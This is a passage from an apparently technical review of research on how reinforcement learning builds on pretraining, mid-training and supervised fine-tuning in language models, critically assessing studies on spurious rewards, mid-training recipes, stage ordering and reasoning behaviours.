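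The comparison with SFT gives stronger evidence. An agent trained on worked solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 bridge questions. The reinforcement learning agent could solve nine that the SFT agent could not, and the reverse was true of one. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This supports claim 3, that supervised training generalises less well, at least when the supervised examples follow a single rigid pattern.

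*KARL* (2026) reports larger gains for a search agent built from GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts is too few to rule out amplification of skills the starting model already had. For example, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in sixteen, and raising its success rate to 35% gives it a 58% chance in two. More interestingly, 37% of the questions the starting model could not solve became partly solved, although the developers had left all such questions out of training.

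### When random rewards work

Many of these comparisons use Qwen models, which is risky because Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with different rewards. Training with correct labels raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Such rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse.

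A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from what the model had already learned. Shao and colleagues identified one relevant habit, writing part of an answer as Python code without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

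Writing code more often explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, 11.5 points above its starting score. Training with random rewards raised the score by nearly twice that much, so something else must have improved too.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative change, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while one with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. As a result, random upward and downward updates do not cancel out, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly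 change how varied the model's output is.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes internal changes through which uninformative rewards could bring out memorised answers. The second study counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the study sets out to explain. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit the contamination explanation. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct labels raised them by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data cutoff, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

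Later work also found the effect outside Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards many times, using different random seeds. The checkpoint started at 20.5% on grade-school mathematics, and some runs made large gains, with one reaching 68.5%. Large gains occurred even when the training questions were random tokens inside a mathematics template, but not without the template. Results varied so much between runs that researchers who did only a few could easily conclude that random rewards do not improve OLMo.

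A weak starting score can exaggerate what reinforcement learning adds, whether or not the rewards are random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique of the baselines in several papers including *Spurious Rewards*, argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples. In one test by Du and colleagues, such examples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well below the trained model's 61.4%.

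These problems affect the evidence on both sides. A gain on a Qwen model may come from a recovered habit or a remembered answer, and a base model's success within 1,024 attempts may also come from memory. Experiments with invented facts or meaningless function names largely avoid this problem. To study ordinary mathematics and programming, researchers need base models with published training data. Ettinger and colleagues released the RL-Zero line of Olmo 3 for this purpose and removed overlaps between its reinforcement learning problems and its pretraining and mid-training text.

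## How developers prepare base models for reinforcement learning

The same reinforcement learning improves some base models far more than others, and Qwen models are among those that gain most. Developers now try to produce such base models, mainly through mid-training. Researchers can also repeat a short mid-training run with different data to test which additions help.

### Making Llama learn like Qwen

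In *OctoThinker*, Zengzhi Wang, Fan Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand. Qwen improved substantially, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

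Llama could do some arithmetic before reinforcement learning. It solved 30% of GSM8K problems when the prompt included eight worked examples. But it seems to have lacked a tendency to work through a problem before answering.

To find out what would help, the researchers mid-trained copies of Llama on different data, using 20 billion tokens for each, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Web pages about mathematics helped, but their quality mattered. MegaMath-Web-Pro led to significant gains, while FineMath-4plus led to marginal ones and did not stop the repetition. Adding questions with short worked answers helped further only when the mix also included about 1% instruction data. Long worked answers helped more but made reinforcement learning unstable, so the researchers changed the prompt and raised the length limit in stages.

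The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from refined mathematical web pages. Training then continued for another 20 billion tokens in three versions, with long worked answers, short ones or both. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on long answers performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B on the mathematics tests, and the other two were slightly behind. Before reinforcement learning, the long-answer version had the lowest average of the three on four core tests (23.5%, against 25.5% and 27.3%), so choosing by that average would have ruled out the version that later performed best.

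This is good evidence that mid-training can make a model respond better to reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics and at this model size. It is weaker evidence about basic skills, because the added data included complete solutions, some of them written by stronger reasoning models. Qwen's scores are also an unreliable target, since on some of these tests they may partly reflect memorization.

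In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the average score across mathematics, programming and science from under 12% to between 29% and 42%. Reinforcement learning alone was much less effective for most of the models and left their AIME scores near zero.

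The choice of data mattered more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. When mid-training included worked science problems, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose by 17 to 28 points during reinforcement learning. Changing the mix of problems in reinforcement learning changed the average score by less than two points. This resembles the experiment with zoo and school stories, in which reinforcement learning helped only in settings the model had already had some training on.

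But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model scored 22.6% before mid-training and 17.3% after mid-training on mathematics alone. Scores that low suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer, and some of the later gain may come from giving usable answers more often.

### Reasoning data early or late

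Mid-training experiments start from models that somebody else pretrained. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. They trained one only on general text, mathematics and code. For the others, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the data. They then trained all the models with SFT, and two of them further with GRPO.

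After all three stages, the model with early reasoning data averaged 56.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for the model without it. On the 2024 AIME, the model with the early data scored 45.2% and the other scored 12.3%.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether more SFT could make up for the missing reasoning data. With twice as much SFT, the model without early reasoning data averaged 34.0% before reinforcement learning, while the weakest of the other models scored 37.3% with the normal amount. They conclude that later training cannot fully replace reasoning data in pretraining.

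However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The models with early reasoning data were trained on about 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining and then also had SFT, so they got more reasoning data in total as well as getting it earlier. A fairer comparison would give the other models the same 200 billion tokens in mid-training.

Post-training also seems to have hurt the model without early reasoning data. Its average on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, fell from 47.1% after pretraining to 38.9% after post-training, while the other model's average rose from 54.5% to 64.9%. The researchers used different test software at the two points, so the fall may partly reflect answer format. Either way, the final gap between the models reflects more than a difference in reasoning.

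The experiment does offer guidance on which data to use at each stage. A large, varied collection of worked answers was much better than a small, carefully selected one in pretraining, but the small collection was better in SFT. Adding the small collection to the varied one in pretraining made no difference to the base model's average score, but put the model about four points ahead after SFT. The Llama models also had an advantage that appeared only after further training.

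### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

A developer also has to decide how much to spend on mid-training and how much on reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared divisions of a fixed budget in their small models, using a formula that converts reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

T_RL ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

Here N is the number of problems the model attempts, counting repeats; r is the number of attempts at each problem; and L is the length of an attempt in tokens, including the problem.

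The factor 5/3 is the ratio of arithmetic operations in reinforcement learning to those in ordinary training. Ordinary training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes ten. It uses two to generate the token, two to calculate its probability under a fixed reference model and six to update the model. With 1,024 problems per step, six attempts at each and 2,048 tokens per attempt, 100 steps use as much compute as 2.1 billion tokens of mid-training.

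The formula estimates the amount of computation, but reinforcement learning may take longer than this amount suggests because generating text one token at a time uses processors inefficiently. The formula also assumes that every attempt reaches the maximum length, so it overstates the computation used for short answers.

As before, the base model was pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and both later stages focused on problems with 11 to 14. The five divisions gave reinforcement learning 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the budget.

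The best split between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the length of the problems. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the model did best with mostly mid-training, and its pass@1 was highest when reinforcement learning made up 20% of the total. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, 80% reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers report that combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these hardest problems. The best split probably changes because mid-training on worked solutions makes the model reliable at the lengths it has seen, while reinforcement learning helps it solve longer problems. A little mid-training first also helps the model produce more correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reward.

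The main comparison, as described, is uneven because its 100 steps of reinforcement learning use twice as much compute as its billion tokens of mid-training, by the researchers' own formula. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the experiment with matched budgets of different sizes, and the pattern for pass@1 holds.

For pass@128 on the hardest problems, the 80% division was best at a budget equivalent to 4.2 billion tokens, but reinforcement learning alone was best from 8.4 billion upwards. So mid-training saved computation when the budget was small, but the model did not strictly need it. This agrees with the weak form of claim 1. However, the base model could already solve some of the training problems, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a skill is entirely absent.

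### What developers disclose

Mid-training in released models ranges from 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3 to well over a trillion. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports about 600 billion for a model designed for mathematics and search, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports 1.26 trillion for each of two models. In its review of other developers' reports, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1.55 trillion for GLM-5, including 160 billion tokens built from roughly ten million pairs of software problems and the code changes that addressed them.

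*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives one of the fullest accounts of this preparation. The largest model it describes was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion. The pretraining data already contained worked mathematics, code reasoning and planning. Mid-training added long documents, instructions and records of agents using tools. During this stage, the longest text the model could process at once grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

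The developers then began reinforcement learning directly from the mid-trained model. They trained five separate copies, one each for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, and merged their parameters into one model. They applied SFT last, to fix remaining weaknesses such as difficulty with unfamiliar agent software. Mid-training thus prepared the model for reinforcement learning, as SFT does in most pipelines.

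Stages with different names can use similar data. LLM-jp-4's mid-training used collections that NVIDIA had published for post-training. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a mid-training phase that adds specialised data "to improve the starting point for post-training", then a phase that includes examples of agents reasoning. Much of the data that developers add before reinforcement learning therefore gives models practice in whole tasks rather than separate basic skills.

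The success of the strongest 2026 models shows that pipelines of this kind work, but it doesn't alone show that the order of the stages is responsible, because developers change the data, the model and the amount of computation at the same time. To isolate the effect of the order, they would need to train a second model with the same data and computation but a different sequence of stages. The K2-Horizon developers have released checkpoints from every stage, so outside researchers could at least apply the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints from before and after mid-training.

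### Mid-training for agents

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA ran some of the most detailed tests of mid-training for programming agents, using versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model. About 41% of the added data described code changes and the problems that prompted them, 20% came from whole software projects, and 10% recorded agents at work. Another 20% repeated pretraining data to preserve the model's general abilities.

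The table shows results after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and identical SFT. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix real software problems, and in Terminal-Bench, it tries to complete tasks on a command line. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
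| Without agent records | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Full mix | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Most of the gain came from the agent records, which show how to combine reading, editing and testing code. The other data could still teach a specific skill. In a separate test of reconstructing a file from its edit history, the model got 29.8% of the files exactly right when edit histories made up half of a 10-billion-token run, compared with 1.3% without them. But the researchers found that this test and similar ones did not predict results after SFT reliably enough to guide their choices. A model can evidently gain a useful basic skill without becoming a much better agent.

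Reinforcement learning might change that, because it could reward the model for using the skill. The researchers ran only one short test of reinforcement learning, so their main results concern preparation for SFT. They also made each comparison only once and did not test whether using the same number of tokens for longer pretraining or SFT would have helped as much. After mid-training on 280 billion tokens, a larger Nemotron model improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on a benchmark of long programming tasks, but fell by one to two points on two others. NVIDIA does not list this mid-training stage for the released Lightning model.

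Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tested more directly how continued pretraining affects reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an existing model with about a trillion parameters, mainly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave copies of a Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, followed by a little SFT and identical reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss on Cursor's own code before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after a fixed number of steps.

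Cursor tested only three training levels, and the best model had also received the most computation. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with NVIDIA's experience, because Cursor varied the amount of training on one kind of data, while NVIDIA also had to choose between different mixtures. As in the chess experiments, the loss may be a good measure of progress on fixed data but a poor way to choose which data to use.

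The reward during reinforcement learning can be misleading too, because it can understate the benefit of mid-training. *MidTool* (2026) examined mid-training for agents that use software tools. The mid-trained models learned faster at first, but models without mid-training later earned nearly the same reward. The mid-trained models remained clearly better on three benchmarks outside the training environment. Reinforcement learning had taught the other models much of what the training environment required, but less that carried over to new ones.

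## Other orders: earlier reinforcement learning and missing skills

Developers normally finish next-token training before starting reinforcement learning, so researchers can't tell from those models how much next-token training has to come before reinforcement learning. They have tested this by starting reinforcement learning early, by putting rewards into pretraining itself, and by giving extra help to models that almost never succeed.

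### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained each checkpoint three ways: GRPO alone, SFT alone on one worked solution per problem, and SFT followed by GRPO. The main experiment used grade-school math problems like those in GSM8K.

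GRPO helped from 4 billion tokens onwards, about a fifth of the amount usually recommended for a model of this size. At that point it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone reached about the same pass@1 as SFT followed by GRPO.

The earliest results, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, depend on the random seed. Some runs failed, and the reported scores come from runs that worked. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems reached only about 10%, all of it for correct formatting.

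Even this early in pretraining, the model had basic skills. High-quality mathematics made up 20% of the pretraining data, so if the data were evenly mixed, the model had already trained on about 800 million tokens of it. On the MATH benchmark, which has harder problems, GRPO alone scored lower than SFT followed by GRPO throughout pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text narrowed the gap. A model four times as large, pretrained on the original data, scored higher, but GRPO did not improve it by substantially more. The right time to start reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on whether the model has the skills the problems require, as the recipe predicts.

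GRPO alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas GRPO after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing other researchers attribute to reinforcement learning comes from the SFT before it.

That conclusion is too strong. SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably, so GRPO had less to add, and from 10 billion tokens onward both pipelines reached about the same pass@32. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook even trained versions that had no SFT, though often only with more than 32 attempts. Thirty-two attempts are too few to distinguish a new ability from amplification of an existing one.

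Starting reinforcement learning early may not save computation either. In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that models pretrained on more data gained reward faster during reinforcement learning. According to the formula they fitted, a developer with more computation available should use a larger share of it for reinforcement learning, but not cut pretraining much below the usual amount.

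### Rewards inside pretraining

A more radical change is to reward the model for predicting ordinary text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model reasons about what comes next before predicting it. *LoopRPT* (2026) describes the reward as depending on how the prediction compares with the actual continuation. Any document can then supply problems with answers, but many continuations can be equally sensible, so the model may reason well and still receive no reward.

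*RLP* (2025) uses a more forgiving reward. It compares the probability that the model gives the actual next token with and without a piece of reasoning:

reward = log p(next token | text, reasoning) − log p(next token | text)

If reasoning raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If reasoning lowers it from 10% to 5%, the reward is about −0.69. The model therefore gets a useful signal at nearly every position, even when its most probable token is wrong, without an answer key or a checker.

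Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way raised its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. But that model had already been through ordinary pretraining, and the method is meant for the last phase of pretraining. So the experiment uses reinforcement learning earlier than usual but doesn't show that it can replace the earlier training. The reward also works best when the model already knows something relevant. Reasoning about an unfamiliar function name, for example, will rarely make the right output more probable.

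### Raising and lowering the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed how often a model produced a behaviour and then tried to reinforce that behaviour. In their first task, the model had to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely, and trained another copy against it, which made the quotation practically impossible.

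The second task was a single 2025 AIME problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

To earn the all-or-nothing reward, the model had to produce the whole quotation or the right number. For partial credit, the researchers scored the quotation by how many characters would have to change to match the original. On the AIME problem, a larger model checked for five milestones, which together earned up to 0.6, while the right answer earned 1. The table shows the unmodified models' success rates in percent.

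| Task and model | Before | After, all-or-nothing reward | After, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |

After fine-tuning raised the probability of the quotation to between 8% and 43%, reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward raised it above 92% in every model. On the AIME problem, fine-tuning raised the starting rate to 26.6%, and reinforcement learning with either reward then raised it to about 86%. The copies with a suppressed starting probability stayed at zero on both tasks with either reward.

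Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model, but their results support a narrower claim. Partial credit made training work for models that started with success rates of 0.48% and 3.92%, but not for any model that started at a measured zero. For the quotation, zero means no successes in 10,000 samples, which puts the true rate below about 0.03%. For the AIME problem, it means none in 128, so the true rate could have been as high as 2.3%.

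The starting probability doesn't fully explain the results. Qwen2-7B began at 3.52% and learned the quotation almost perfectly, while the AIME model began at 3.92% and stalled at about 10%. At 3.92%, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 27% of the time, so the AIME model can't have stalled because it had no successes to learn from. The AIME test is also a very easy test of partial credit, because the researchers wrote the milestones for one known solution and then tested the model on the same problem.

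Partial credit can go wrong. The suppressed AIME model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, though it never gave the right answer. The researchers gave that reward for reaching all five milestones, and also for the near miss 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice. The model may well have learned only to earn partial credit.

### A long plateau, then sudden success

*RL Grokking Recipe* is a better test of partial credit, because the model had to solve new problems. These were Manufactoria puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts per puzzle. In each puzzle, the model writes a program for a toy factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. For example, the program might have to accept every robot whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue.

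Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with well under 1% of programs fully correct. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The model may have been learning during the plateau. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce about three successes every four steps. If each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, going from 0.01% to 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to 50%, but the first half looks flat on a graph with a linear scale. A developer who gave up after 400 steps would have wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach the task.

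Some easier puzzles also worked as a substitute for partial credit. After basic puzzles, one model practised recognising patterns in the tape and then mastered the target puzzles almost completely. Another practised reading the tape as a binary number, in puzzles that were about as hard, but made little progress on the target puzzles. The helpful practice shared a skill with the target puzzles, which fits the recipe's emphasis on specific skills.

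With partial credit on a harder family of puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose a little, but the model never produced a fully correct program. Partial credit thus helps only when a model can get from partly correct answers to a fully correct one.

These experiments are weak evidence against the recipe's order, because the model could already program and the prompt explained every rule of the factory language. The model lacked a working way to combine the rules, and partial credit or related puzzles helped it find one during reinforcement learning.

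### Solutions from a stronger model

If neither partial credit nor easier problems work, a developer can show the model how to solve hard problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers to every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions, then ran GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level.

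The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the curriculum, 226 of these cases became solvable and 38 others became unsolvable, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

What the models learned is less clear. One of the five, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already been trained to reason at length, yet before the curriculum it solved only 78.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts. Ren and colleagues measured 77.8% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with far fewer attempts. The test conditions in the curriculum study probably kept many good answers from counting, perhaps by cutting them off. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing answers properly, which the teacher's solutions also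 demonstrated. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of choosing the problems.

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReLIFT, which supplies solutions during reinforcement learning instead of between rounds. When all of the model's attempts at a question fail, ReLIFT adds a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, to a collection. Once the collection fills a batch, ReLIFT trains the model on it for one step of SFT and then returns to GRPO.

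With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReLIFT averaged 52.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 49.0% for SFT alone. When Ma and colleagues instead used solutions to questions that the model could sometimes solve, the average fell to 45.5%. They accept that their experiments amount to distillation, though human experts could in principle write the solutions.

ReLIFT also beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which averaged about 51%, but that comparison may have been unfair. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found two bugs in widely used SFT software. The more serious one discarded most of the data in each update under certain settings. The ReLIFT team used affected software for SFT, so the bug probably weakened its SFT results, but the team has not released the exact settings needed to confirm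 this.

The table shows averages, in percent, from tests by Limozin and colleagues with working software. The two columns use different sets of mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |

The gap is largest for Llama, whose pretraining put less emphasis on mathematics. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the maximum reward, while under ReLIFT it never passed 30%. This is good evidence for using SFT before reinforcement learning when a model is weak.

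However, SFT used all of the roughly 46,000 worked solutions, while ReLIFT needed about 8,600 in its original experiment. Ma and colleagues compared the two methods with equal numbers of solutions, but probably with the faulty software. A comparison with equal numbers of solutions and working software would settle the matter, but nobody in this exchange reports one.

Averaging an SFT update and a GRPO update at every step gave Bansal and colleagues the best pass@32 of any method they tried with one solution per problem, though pass@1 was lower than with either SFT or GRPO alone. In all these methods, the missing skill still comes from worked solutions. The methods alter the timing of those solutions, so they challenge the strict separation of the stages more than the claim that reinforcement learning depends on the model having the skills.

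### Learning basic skills and their combinations together

Yuan and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning at a larger scale could teach basic skills and compositions at the same time. The closest experiment that used only rewards is another from *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a moving container, and a program earned a reward only if it passed every test.

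After about 200 steps, the success rate on training problems jumped to around 70%. The model then also solved 60–70% of test problems that combined two complications, which it had never trained on and had almost never solved before. Rewarding single string functions, by contrast, did not teach the model to combine them. The researchers suggest that programming is different because the model can often combine two features by putting both pieces of code into one program.

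So one stage of reinforcement learning can improve both the separate skills and their combinations. But the model had learned to write programs in pretraining, and simulating even one complication takes a program with many parts, so each skill the study treats as single is already a composition of simpler ones.

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continued to teach basic skills during reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text. Another 510 million tokens of worked puzzles demonstrated basic reasoning operations, which the model had to combine in new ways during reinforcement learning. In the usual staged version, the worked puzzles came between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the mixed version, they appeared in the last part of pretraining and again throughout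 reinforcement learning.

The mixed version reached higher accuracy and a higher pass@16 with the same total computation. A sharp boundary between the stages is therefore unnecessary and may waste computation. But the model learned the basic operations from worked examples before it received any rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards alone could have taught them.

Kong and colleagues came closer to testing that. They left four string functions out of the supervised examples but included them in reinforcement learning, and the model seems to have learned very little about them. Their runs were small, though, and a calculation suggests how a larger one might succeed. Suppose a model correctly guesses what an unfamiliar function does 1% of the time. On single-function problems, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would then contain a success, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from.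 If a problem combines two unfamiliar functions and the guesses are independent, only about 0.16% of groups would contain one.

If a run mixed single-function and two-function problems, the model would probably learn the single functions first, which would then make the combinations learnable. The model would still acquire the skills in the recipe's order, but without a separate first stage. A run with only two-function problems would need about 6,900 attempts at a given pair for an even chance of one success, which would take a lot of compute but is possible. A larger run is much less likely to help with invented facts, because there are far more possible answers to guess from.

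## Which skills must come first, and how to test for them

The evidence for needing a skill before reinforcement learning is strongest for facts and single operations. Models that lacked a string function, or could not read facts from a prompt, gained little from rewards on problems that required those skills. Missing facts are harder to make up for than missing operations because a model is less likely to guess a fact than an operation.

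The evidence that chaining steps must come first is mixed. In the grammar experiment, shortcuts reliably appeared only after pretraining on longer runs of contractions. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to nest functions after practising them one at a time, but its ordinary pretraining had surely included nested function calls. There is less evidence that routing, the choice of which earlier results to use, must come first. Kong and colleagues removed one way of routing from reinforcement learning, but the model had already seen it in supervised examples.

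Planning and habits such as checking one's work are harder to isolate, because most pretrained models already have them to some degree.

### Checking and backtracking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on the Countdown number puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from around step 30.

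The researchers looked for four behaviours in the answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed more of them than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

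Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the behaviours directly. They fine-tuned copies of each model on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen behaviours, always including backtracking. After reinforcement learning, these copies of Llama did at least as well as Qwen. Other copies, trained on empty reasoning or on placeholder text as long as the real solutions, reached only about 30–35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

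Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the same behaviours. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a solution might include the attempt 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, a note that this is too low, and another attempt, but still end with a wrong expression. Llama could already add and subtract, but it lacked the habit of continuing after a failure.

That habit matters a great deal in Countdown, where success depends on search. Suppose each expression the model tries has a 3% chance of being right. A model that commits to its first idea succeeds 3% of the time, while one that tries ten expressions and can recognise a correct one succeeds about 26% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has far more successes to learn from, even though the second model is no better at arithmetic.

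Gandhi and colleagues also tried teaching the four behaviours through continued pretraining. They sorted mathematical web pages by how much of these behaviours they contained, then had a model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of the behaviour-rich text matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, while Llama trained on the same amount of behaviour-poor text improved little.

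This is good evidence that behaviours a model already has can speed up reinforcement learning, at least on a search puzzle. It doesn't show that all four are necessary. Unmodified Llama still improved, and when the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two.

A model can check its work often and still check it badly. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones.

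### Planning, execution and the "coverage wall"

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) divide problem solving into planning (choosing the steps), execution (carrying them out) and verification. They measured planning and execution in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, before and after GRPO training on mathematics. They sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem and used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each answer contained every essential step of the reference solution and, if so, whether the steps were carried out correctly.

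Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Execution depended much more on model size than planning did, and GRPO mainly improved execution. In one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", although the choice made no difference to the mathematics. GRPO reduced elementary mistakes and contradictions, but not errors in high-school mathematics.

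The gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty. On training problems that the model had solved in 40% of attempts, its success rate rose by 45 points. The largest gain on test problems was about 35 points, on those it had solved about 60% of the time. After GRPO, the model could solve two previously unsolved problems in a sample of the training set and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this limit the "coverage wall" and attribute it to weak planning.

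The paper's own measurements only partly support that explanation. Most answers already contained a valid plan, so the average can't show whether poor planning caused the failures on the few unsolved problems. Missing knowledge is another plausible cause, since errors in high-school mathematics persisted.

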